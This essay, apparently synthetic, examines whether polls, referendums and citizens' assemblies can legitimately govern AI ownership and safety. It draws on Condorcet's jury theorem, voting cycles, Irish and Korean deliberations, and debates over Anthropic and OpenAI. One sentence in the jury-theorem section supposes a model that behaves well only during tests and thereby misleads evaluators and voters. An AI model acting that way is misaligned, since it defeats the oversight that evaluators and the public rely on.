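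### What happens when people hear the other side?

Blue Rose came closest to presenting a trade-off. It asked people to choose between helping workers who lose their jobs, "even if that means limiting" technology companies' profits, and encouraging innovation so that the United States stays ahead, even if jobs disappear. Helping workers won by 58% to 20%, with 22% unsure. Trump voters also favored it, by 50% to 24%. The question is about priorities and would fit a tax or a retraining scheme as well as a public shareholding. But the result shows that people can support limiting the companies' profits even when the question mentions the race with other countries.

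The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation usually briefs people on a proposal and shows them arguments for and against before asking for their decision. When it asked about deepfakes (realistic fake videos, images or recordings), 80% favoured banning them from political advertisements and 80% favoured compulsory labels. In 2024 the figures were 84% and 83%. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers. But a transfer of shares worth trillions of dollars would have far more determined opponents, since few people have anything to lose from a ban on deceptive advertisements.

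California's Proposition 37 shows how such opponents can reduce support for an initiative. The 2012 measure would have required labels on genetically modified food. That September, a University of Southern California and Los Angeles Times poll that asked about a benefit of the measure found 61% in favour. Food and seed companies then spent heavily on advertisements warning of higher grocery bills, and the initiative lost in November with 48.6% of the vote.

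### What does "too fast" mean?

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported in October that 64% of Americans held that view in a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. This finding is more secure than the 69% figure for the stock transfer, because other pollsters had already found similar results. YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* reported that 65% thought AI was developing too fast in a poll that ended on 1 June, while 22% were content with the pace and 1% wanted it faster. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents thought it was too fast. Blue Rose had found 57% early in the year.

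The two findings together do not show support for a single programme. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want legal limits on the pace of development, a public takeover, help for workers or just fewer chatbots at school. Public shareholdings could even work against a slowdown, since slower growth would probably mean smaller payments. None of these polls asked people whether they would accept a smaller dividend in return for slower development, which would reveal more about their priorities than either percentage does.

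### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly is meant to show what people would think if they had time to study a question. Organisers usually invite thousands of people at random. They then draw lots among those who accept to form a smaller group that matches the population on traits such as age, sex, education and region. The members hear from experts and campaigners, question them, and discuss the evidence in small groups with a trained facilitator. They then vote on recommendations. Organisers normally pay members for their time so that people with low incomes or small children can take part.

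A related method, the deliberative poll, asks members the same questions before and after they deliberate and does not require them to agree on a report. South Korea used one in 2017 to help decide whether to abandon two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, as President Moon Jae-in had promised. His government stopped construction for three months and asked a panel of citizens to advise on whether to resume it. Of the 500 people selected, 471 stayed to the end.

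| Opinion of the panel | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the reactors | 36.6% | 57.2% |
| Abandon them | 27.6% | 39.4% |
| Undecided | 35.8% | 3.3% |

Both sides gained as undecided members made up their minds, but those who wanted to finish the reactors gained more. When the organisers removed the undecided option, 59.5% voted to finish them. The government accepted the result, although it had campaigned for the opposite. A majority of the panel also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future, which a yes-or-no vote on the two reactors would not have shown.

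Self-selection is the main weakness of these methods. Most people ignore the invitation, and those who give up several weekends may care more about politics than neighbours of the same age and income. The organisers also choose the question and the experts.

### What citizens have concluded about AI

In 2019 two English citizens' juries, each with 18 members, spent five days on whether AI systems should have to explain their decisions. They considered cases in which a system that could explain its decisions would be less accurate. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, the jurors mostly preferred accuracy. For hiring staff and deciding which offenders could join a rehabilitation scheme, they put more weight on explanations. An opinion poll that asked whether AI should be "explainable" would probably have found a large majority in favour and missed the difference between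 these uses.

Belgium brought together 60 residents, chosen by lot, to discuss AI over three weekends in 2024, when it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. In their recommendations, which were advisory, the residents welcomed AI in areas such as healthcare but wanted strong public oversight and better education about AI.

Taiwan's deliberation had a more direct effect. In early 2024 fraudsters were using deepfakes of celebrities in online advertisements. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, and 447 people joined an online discussion in small groups. They supported requiring platforms to verify who had paid for an advertisement and to share the liability if they didn't. Parliament passed a law along those lines that July. The problem was narrow, almost everyone disliked it, and the government already wanted to act, so the case is better evidence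 that deliberation can help shape a law than that it can settle a bitter dispute.

Companies have organised forums too. Stanford University ran one for Meta in 2023 with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants generally became more positive about AI's effects after discussing it, and many accepted chatbots that behave like people as long as users know they are talking to a chatbot. Meta chose the subject, how chatbots should behave, and did not ask participants whether a company like Meta should control chatbots.

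None of these groups considered who should own AI companies. An assembly on the Sanders bill would have to hear what the fund might pay, how dilution would affect existing shareholders, and who would cast the public's votes. Members might want only the income or only the control, a preference that a poll on the complete package cannot measure.

### An assembly for the whole world

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), by the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposes an assembly to help set the speed of AI development. The assembly would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. The proposal appeared 11 days after Dario Amodei called for slower progress.

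Landemore and Tang's case depends on the claim that the AI race is a "stag hunt", a game named after a story of Rousseau's. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Each would rather share the stag, and leaves only for fear that someone else will leave first. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

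The table illustrates the difference with invented numbers, which show how good each outcome is for one country.

| What the country does | If its rival slows down | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down | 10 | 0 |
| Races, in a stag hunt | 6 | 6 |
| Races, in a prisoner's dilemma | 12 | 6 |

If the rival slows down with probability p, slowing down is worth 10p on average. In the stag hunt, racing is always worth 6, so the country should slow down if p is above 0.6. Good evidence about the rival's behaviour could raise p above 0.6 without any threat or punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better at every value of p, so evidence alone doesn't give the country a reason to slow down.

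Landemore and Tang argue that this evidence needs "a witness that is credible to all parties" as well as technical checks. Outside evaluators can inspect a company's models, but the company hires them and defines the danger thresholds. Another company might not trust their verdict, and a rival government would be even less likely to. An assembly that answered to neither side could be more convincing.

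The stag hunt is the right description if both Washington and Beijing believe that racing could end in disaster even for the winner. A government that considers the danger small, or expects a lead in AI to bring lasting military superiority, is in the prisoner's dilemma. An assembly might change a government's mind about the danger, but that is harder than reassuring it about a rival.

Membership would also be contentious. If 100 members mirrored the world's population, about 17 would come from China and only four from the United States, which has most of the leading developers. American politicians would probably object, and they might also doubt that Chinese members could speak freely when they had to go home afterwards. Giving the two countries more seats might win their governments' support, but it would make the assembly less representative of humanity.

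The assembly's members could not check a data centre or test a model themselves, so they would still depend on technical experts. They could decide how much risk is acceptable, which is a question of values, but only after experts had told them how large the risk was. If evaluators disagreed, as they often do about AI, each government could accept the experts it preferred and reject the assembly's conclusion.

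The philosopher Cristina Lafont has a more general objection to giving citizens' assemblies authority. In *Democracy Without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that people outside an assembly would have to defer blindly to members they did not elect and cannot remove. Those members may resemble the public when they arrive, but their opinions change as they learn, while the public's do not. Defenders can reply that a few chief executives now make these decisions, and the public did not choose them either. That is a good reason to let an assembly advise, but it does not give the assembly a right to make binding decisions.

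A global assembly can be held. In 2021 organisers used a population map to pick 100 places at random, and local groups recruited one person from each for an assembly on climate change. Members met online with interpreters and presented a declaration at the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow. Governments had no duty to respond, and the declaration had little visible influence on the negotiations. To have more influence, an AI assembly would need the main governments or companies to promise something before it met, such as a public answer to each recommendation. South Korea's panel on nuclear reactors mattered because the government had paused construction and agreed to respect the result.

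### California's initiatives

To put a new law on California's November 2026 ballot, campaigners needed 546,651 valid signatures, equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. They normally had 180 days to collect them. Campaigns usually pay professional collectors millions of dollars to gather that many.

Two of the initiatives proposed for 2026 would have created new state regulators, an AI Safety Commission and a Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission. The second was aimed at AI companies registered as public benefit corporations, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These corporations must consider the public interest as well as profit. Both plans would have extended public control through regulation, at the weaker end of the scale, without transferring shares to the state.

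Neither initiative gathered enough signatures to qualify for the ballot. Their failure is little evidence of public opinion, because voters never voted on them. It shows that a proposal needs money or a large organisation behind it long before polling day, even in a state where most people tell pollsters they want tighter control of AI companies.

In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill to restrict children's use of companion chatbots. The campaign group Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot initiative on the subject, and OpenAI filed a rival one. In January 2026 the two combined their plans in a single measure, which would have required companies to estimate users' ages, offer parental controls and submit to independent safety audits. OpenAI promised $10 million for the campaign. The sponsors later set the measure aside and asked the legislature to pass a law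 instead.

An initiative can influence policy without a vote by giving its sponsors something to bargain with. In 2018 the property developer Alastair Mactaggart had enough signatures for a privacy initiative in California, but withdrew it when the legislature passed a similar law. Legislators preferred their own version because they could amend it more easily. But the public sees only the final bargain, and a company that can afford its own initiative has a stronger bargaining position than a group of parents.

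Mactaggart returned in 2020 with Proposition 24, which 56% of voters approved. It created a privacy agency with a guaranteed budget and required it to write rules on automated decisions. The agency completed them in 2025, after business groups had persuaded it to narrow earlier drafts. The agency is the nearest precedent for the proposed AI commissions. Voters can create a lasting technology regulator but cannot supervise the details of its work.

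### Local votes on data centres

Local votes have been about something more tangible, because residents can see a data centre and worry about its effect on their electricity bills. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, opposition to local data centres grew quickly between February–March and June–July 2026, from 58% to 70% among people under 30 and from 41% to 57% among those aged 65 or over. Heavy AI users had become almost as opposed as other people, at 60%.

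In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a rule requiring the city to get their consent before granting large tax incentives to developers. A developer was already building a large data centre there for OpenAI and Oracle, and the rule did not stop that project. It gave residents a say over future subsidies, but not over the models that companies train in the data centres.

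## What could a referendum on AI establish, and what could it not?

Port Washington's residents could vote on tax incentives because their city grants them. A vote on who owns AI companies, or on what they may build, would have to be held by a government with power over those companies. Most leading AI companies are American, and the United States has no national referendum. It came closest to creating one in January 1938, when the House of Representatives voted 209 to 188 against taking up a constitutional amendment that would have required a national vote before most declarations of war.

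Twenty-four US states let citizens propose laws or constitutional amendments. California is the obvious place to propose public ownership of AI, since OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, but a state's power to take over a company is limited. In the 1980s the city of Oakland tried to buy the Raiders, its American football team, by compulsory purchase to stop the owner moving it to Los Angeles. California's Supreme Court held in 1982 that a city could in principle take a business this way, but three years later a lower court ruled that taking the team would interfere too much with commerce between states. An AI company with customers in every state would have at least as strong an argument against a takeover.

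Swiss citizens can force a vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures within 18 months. The result is binding, but an amendment on AI could control only what AI companies do in Switzerland. Britain's Parliament can call a referendum on any subject and usually makes it advisory.

### Authority, legitimacy and preferences

People may call for a vote on AI to give a decision legal authority or political legitimacy, to learn what the public wants, or to get evidence on factual questions, such as whether a model is safe. A referendum can serve the first three purposes under certain conditions, but it is much less reliable on facts.

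A referendum's legal authority comes from the law that sets it up. Before Britain voted on a new electoral system in 2011, Parliament had required ministers to introduce the system if voters approved it. Voters rejected it. The act that set up the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union imposed no such duty. The Supreme Court ruled in January 2017 that the government needed a new act of Parliament to begin leaving.

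Yet the 2016 vote had great political force. Most MPs had wanted to stay in the EU, but the House of Commons voted 498 to 114 for the bill to begin leaving. A result has this effect when politicians on the losing side believe that the rules were fair and that ignoring the voters would harm them more than obeying. Berlin's mayor evidently did not hold both beliefs after the 2021 vote on the city's landlords.

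A referendum also shows what people prefer, and it counts everyone who votes instead of a sample. But it usually shows only which of two answers they chose. In 2016, 51.9% of UK voters chose to leave the EU, but the ballot didn't specify what should replace membership. MPs voted on a range of alternatives in the spring of 2019 and rejected every one. A majority for "public ownership of AI" would leave similar questions open unless the ballot also specified the size of the stake, the price and who would vote the public's shares.

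### Can a majority discover whether AI is safe?

The best argument that a vote can reveal facts is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently picks the correct one with probability p. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter. Its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows, as *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) explains. For an odd number of voters n, that chance is the sum of

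C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

for every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n.

| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

If 101 voters are each right 55% of the time, about 56 are right on average, and chance typically moves that number up or down by five. A majority is 51, so most of the voters will sometimes be wrong. With 1,001 voters, the average is 551, a majority is 501, and chance typically moves the number by only 16, so a wrong majority is much less likely. But if each voter is slightly less reliable than a coin toss, a large electorate will almost certainly choose the wrong answer.

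The theorem also fails when voters make the same mistakes. Suppose everyone relies on one safety report, which is sound three times in four. Each voter has a 65% chance of being right when the report is sound and a 25% chance when it is misleading, which comes to 55% overall (0.75 × 65% + 0.25 × 25%). But the majority in a large electorate is right only when the report is sound, so its accuracy stays at 75% whether a thousand people vote or a hundred million.

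*Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the electorate grows, the majority's chance of error approaches the chance that whatever the voters have in common makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right. The paper also estimates that n voters are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters, where γ is the correlation between any two votes. This number can never exceed 1/γ. At a correlation of 0.1, the vote share of a thousand people varies about as much as that of ten independent voters.

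A majority can judge better than the average voter even when votes are correlated. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes a 1992 result by Krishna Ladha that gives conditions for this. Correlation can even help if different groups tend to make opposite mistakes. An electorate with several rival sources of information may therefore judge better than one that trusts a single source.

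But informing voters tends to make them less independent. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, find a basic tension between voters' independence and their competence. On AI, for example, voters could learn from the few experts who have tested the leading models, but they would then share those experts' errors. Another remedy for ignorance is to give more competent voters more weight. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that the theorem's conditions are very unlikely to hold without such weights, though it would leave everyone at least one vote. Someone would then have to decide who was competent to judge AI, and many of the people with the strongest claim work for the AI companies.

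"Is this AI system safe?" is fairly close to the kind of question Condorcet had in mind, because it has a correct answer once people agree on which harms count and how likely they can be allowed to be. But voters, like the members of a citizens' assembly, would have to rely on the model's developer and a handful of evaluators. A model that behaved well only during tests could mislead the evaluators and, through them, the whole electorate. The vote would also come too late, since Britain's 2016 referendum took place 13 months after the government introduced the bill for it, and a leading AI model would be out of date after that long. Voters are better placed to decide how much risk they will accept and who must prove that a model stays within that limit.

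The jury theorem applies less well to the question of who should own advanced AI. Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems. A shareholder in Anthropic and a translator who has lost work to its models may want opposite things without either being mistaken. A vote can settle that conflict, but it cannot show that the losing side was wrong. Some parts of the question are factual, such as whether a state-owned developer would fall behind its rivals, and voters would again depend on the same few sources to judge them.

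### Three options and no stable winner

Condorcet also found that majorities can contradict themselves when there are more than two options. The table shows an invented electorate with three opinions about AI companies.

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Private ownership | Public stake | Nationalisation |
| 33% | Public stake | Nationalisation | Private ownership |
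| 32% | Nationalisation | Private ownership | Public stake |

Each ranking makes sense on its own. People in the last group might think a government with a stake would have a reason to protect the companies but too little power to direct them, which could seem worse than either owning them outright or staying out.

As a group, however, these voters prefer private ownership to a stake, a stake to nationalisation, and nationalisation to private ownership. Every option loses to one of the others, so the result depends on how the ballot is designed.

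| What the ballot asks | Winner |
|---|---|
| Keep private ownership or take a stake? | Private ownership, 67% to 33% |
| Keep private ownership or nationalise? | Nationalisation, 65% to 35% |
| Take a stake or nationalise? | Public stake, 68% to 32% |
| Choose one of the three, and the most votes wins | Private ownership, with 35% |
| Choose one of the three, then a run-off between the top two | Private ownership, 67% to 33% |

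If the companies are private to begin with, these voters would reject the stake but approve nationalisation, the more drastic change. A government that opposed both could hold a vote only on the stake and then announce that the public had rejected state ownership. Campaigners for nationalisation could put their own proposal to the same voters and win almost two-thirds of the vote.

Swiss ballots handle some of these problems well. When parliament answers an initiative with its own proposal, voters can approve both and say which they prefer if both pass. That tie-break would not apply here, because a nationalisation initiative would pass with 65% and a counter-proposal for a stake would fail with 33%. The country would nationalise the companies even though 68% of voters preferred the stake.

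Cycles like this are probably uncommon. If every possible ranking were equally popular, a large vote on three options would produce a cycle about 9% of the time. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles cannot occur if everyone places the options along the same line, say from less state control to more, and prefers options closer to their own favourite. Sweden's three nuclear options of 1980 probably fitted that pattern. In the AI example, the cycle disappears if the last group puts the stake second, because the stake then beats both alternatives. A poll that asked people to rank all the options could check for a cycle before anyone wrote the ballot. The 69% support for transferring half of AI companies' stock to the public cannot show whether there is a cycle, because the question offered no alternative.

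### How much do voters need to know?

Most voters would not read a long bill on AI ownership, but they might still vote sensibly. In November 1988, Californians faced five competing initiatives on insurance, after campaigns that cost more than $80 million. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County as they left the polls. In a 1994 study, he compared voters who knew the details of the measures with those who knew few details but knew which measures the insurance industry supported. The two groups voted in much the same way, while voters who knew neither the details nor the industry's position voted differently.

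Lupia's survey shows that a shortcut can make up for missing details, but it doesn't show that the well-informed voters chose what was best for them. Later research found limits to shortcuts. In 1996 Larry Bartels estimated that if everyone had been fully informed in six American presidential elections, individuals' chances of supporting a given candidate would have changed by about ten percentage points on average, and the national results by about three. In mock election campaigns, Richard Lau and David Redlawsk (2001) found that shortcuts helped people who knew a lot about politics pick the candidate who suited them, but made novices more likely to choose badly.

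The insurers' position was a useful clue because insurers and drivers wanted opposite things from a law on prices. AI companies' positions are a weaker guide for voters because the companies disagree and their motives are harder to judge. OpenAI has offered the government a stake, while Anthropic has asked for stricter rules, and voters might see either move as public-spirited or as an attempt to hold back competitors. In November 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that regulators would eliminate open-source models, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*.

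The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* warns that theorists often idealise citizens. Some hope people will set aside their own interests when they reason together, while others hope that combining enough individual opinions will produce good decisions. A campaign over half the AI industry's stock would test both hopes severely.

### Campaigns that use AI

AI could also change how initiatives reach the ballot and how campaigns persuade voters. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) argues that AI will make citizens' initiatives cheaper and more frequent by drafting laws, organising supporters and tailoring messages to each voter. He values initiatives as "safety valves" for public discontent but fears that synthetic campaigns will overwhelm real debate. He imagines a European country in 2029 where AI drafts an initiative for mass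 deportations and organises the signature drive within days. Invented neighbours and soldiers then argue for it online, and the initiative passes with 58% of the vote.

Some of his evidence is weak. He lists the 2016 Brexit vote among those that AI affected, but today's text and voice generators did not exist then. California also still requires initiative signatures on paper, so software alone would not have got the two AI initiatives that failed to qualify there in 2026 onto the ballot. Persuasion experiments give better grounds for concern. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues had Massachusetts residents talk to a chatbot that argued for or against a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and found large effects on their opinions.

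Voters in a referendum on AI might also ask ChatGPT or Claude about a measure to take half of OpenAI or Anthropic. This would be a problem because the company would be advising voters on a measure in which it had a stake. Altman's suggested safeguards include watermarks that identify AI-generated content and independent audits. Watermarks would not help, since these voters would already know they were using a chatbot, but audits might. Auditors could ask every major chatbot the same questions throughout the campaign and publish the answers. The law could also require companies to disclose any instructions they had given their models about the measure.

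### Minorities, owners and people without a vote

A state referendum cannot override the federal Constitution. In 1964, 65% of California's voters approved an amendment that protected owners' freedom to refuse to sell or rent a home to anyone they chose. The amendment in effect cancelled the state's laws against racial discrimination in housing, and the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1967. The same limit would apply to an AI initiative. If voters approved taking shareholders' property, the state would still have to compensate the shareholders.

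In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley objects to majority control even where it would be lawful. He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, and asks whether the Muslims could ever build a mosque if the whole town had to approve it. He argues that a democracy should make room for people who want very different things. This is a strong argument against letting a majority decide what other adults may ask a chatbot. It is a weaker argument against a vote on releasing a model that can break into computer networks, because the damage could reach people who never used it.

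Every referendum also depends on an earlier decision about who may vote. Scotland let 16- and 17-year-olds and resident EU citizens vote on independence in 2014. Two years later, the United Kingdom excluded 16- and 17-year-olds from the Brexit vote, along with resident EU citizens other than those from Ireland, Malta and Cyprus. Leaving the EU would affect the people it excluded at least as much as those who could vote. A referendum cannot settle who may vote, because someone would first have to decide who could vote in it.

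One common principle is that everyone who must obey a law should have a say in it, so Americans alone could decide whether to nationalise an American company. Another is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that this second principle, taken seriously, would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. That sounds absurd for most laws but less so for advanced AI. A Californian referendum would leave out about 88% of Americans as well as the rest of the world.

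A column in the *Crossed Wires* series in South Africa's Daily Maverick asks when the rest of the world consented to AI and calls for a referendum on technologies that affect all humanity. No institution has the authority to hold a global referendum, and American politicians would probably object to being heavily outnumbered. They might have the same objection to the global assembly that Landemore and Tang propose.

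A national referendum has a better claim to restrain AI than to authorise it, because people abroad cannot vote in it. If a country votes to let its companies release a dangerous model, it also accepts the danger for foreigners, who had no say. A vote to stop the release imposes no new danger on them, although it may deny them a useful product.

### Does AI need the public's direct consent?

The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that AI companies are trying to build machines that replace people, and that "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." He thinks a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build the technology at all, whereas companies ask people how they would adjust it. Anthropic, for example, worked with a nonprofit to ask roughly 1,000 Americans which principles should guide Claude,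 but kept the right to decide how to use the answers. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* likewise accuses the companies of deploying dangerous technology without the people's consent.

In an interview that CBS broadcast in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had elected him and Sam Altman. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one," as Rogelberg reported. He also said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making decisions about AI.

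In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei how Anthropic should choose Claude's principles. Amodei said representative governments might contribute, but added, "I wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow." In June, however, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a law that would require independent testing and let the government block unsafe models. He described public concern about AI as "democratic accountability working as it should".

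On 13 September CBS asked Amodei whether he would give up the technology to the government. According to the transcript Lovely quotes, he feared that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He suggested "some kind of joint governance" by democratic governments and said this would take years to arrange. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wrote on 25 November that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination.

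Lovely concludes that Amodei treats democratic involvement as nice to have in a few years. That is unfair to the June essay, which called for Congress to pass binding rules immediately. But Lovely's main objection still holds, because a testing law governs which finished models a company may release but does not establish whether the public wants companies to build AI that can do everyone's job.

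The usual reply is that nobody voted for electricity, cars or the internet either. People chose whether to use them, and elected legislatures dealt with the harm. A referendum on every invention would stop most of them, including many that people came to value. But buying a product is weak evidence that the buyer consents to its successors, and people who lose their jobs to AI may never have used it.

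Many countries require a direct vote for some decisions, particularly changes to the constitution, because these alter how the country is governed. The dispute over consent therefore depends largely on how much change AI will bring. Someone who expects AI to resemble the internet can reasonably leave decisions about it to legislators. Amodei expects something closer to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and fears that it could help a government or company seize power. If he is right, Lovely has a much stronger case for a direct vote.

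Lovely asks whether any public would vote to allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever more capable AI. This would be a better ballot question than AI in general because a law could define and forbid the activity. He predicts that voters would refuse, but this is untested. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, but some might change their minds if a campaign emphasised new medicines or competition from China.

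### Letting an assembly prepare the question

Whoever writes the ballot strongly influences the result, so some governments have asked a citizens' assembly to work on the question first. Ireland is the best-known example, because its constitution can change only by referendum. In 2016 the government asked 99 citizens, chosen at random and chaired by a judge, to consider the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. They spent five weekends on the subject between November 2016 and April 2017.

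The members first rejected keeping the ban as it was, then decided that parliament should have the power to legislate, and finally voted on the grounds and time limits the law should allow. On the most contentious point, 64% favoured allowing abortion without requiring a reason, at least early in pregnancy. A parliamentary committee reviewed their recommendations, and the government published an outline of the new law before polling day. Voters therefore had a good idea of what would follow if the ban was removed, unlike British voters in 2016. In May 2018, 66% voted to remove it.

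In 2004, a citizens' assembly of 160 people designed a new voting system for the Canadian province of British Columbia. The government had promised to hold a referendum on whatever the assembly recommended. Nearly 58% voted for the new system in 2005, but the government had set the threshold at 60%, so the old system stayed.

A government can also weaken an assembly's recommendations before putting them to a vote. Another Irish assembly wanted the constitution to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The government instead proposed an amendment saying the state would "strive" to support care within families, and about 74% of voters rejected it in March 2024. Many people had criticised the weaker wording, though voters had other reasons to vote no, including confusion about the amendment's legal effects.

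A citizens' assembly on AI could rank private ownership, a public stake and nationalisation, and find out whether its members' preferences formed a cycle. If they did, it could explain publicly why it chose a particular pair of options for the ballot. It could also insist that the government publish a price range and a draft law before the vote. Ireland's abortion process took 18 months from the assembly's first weekend on the subject to polling day, and AI developers would release several generations of models in that time. The referendum question would therefore have to concern something that outlasts any one model, such as who must approve a release or who holds the public's shares.
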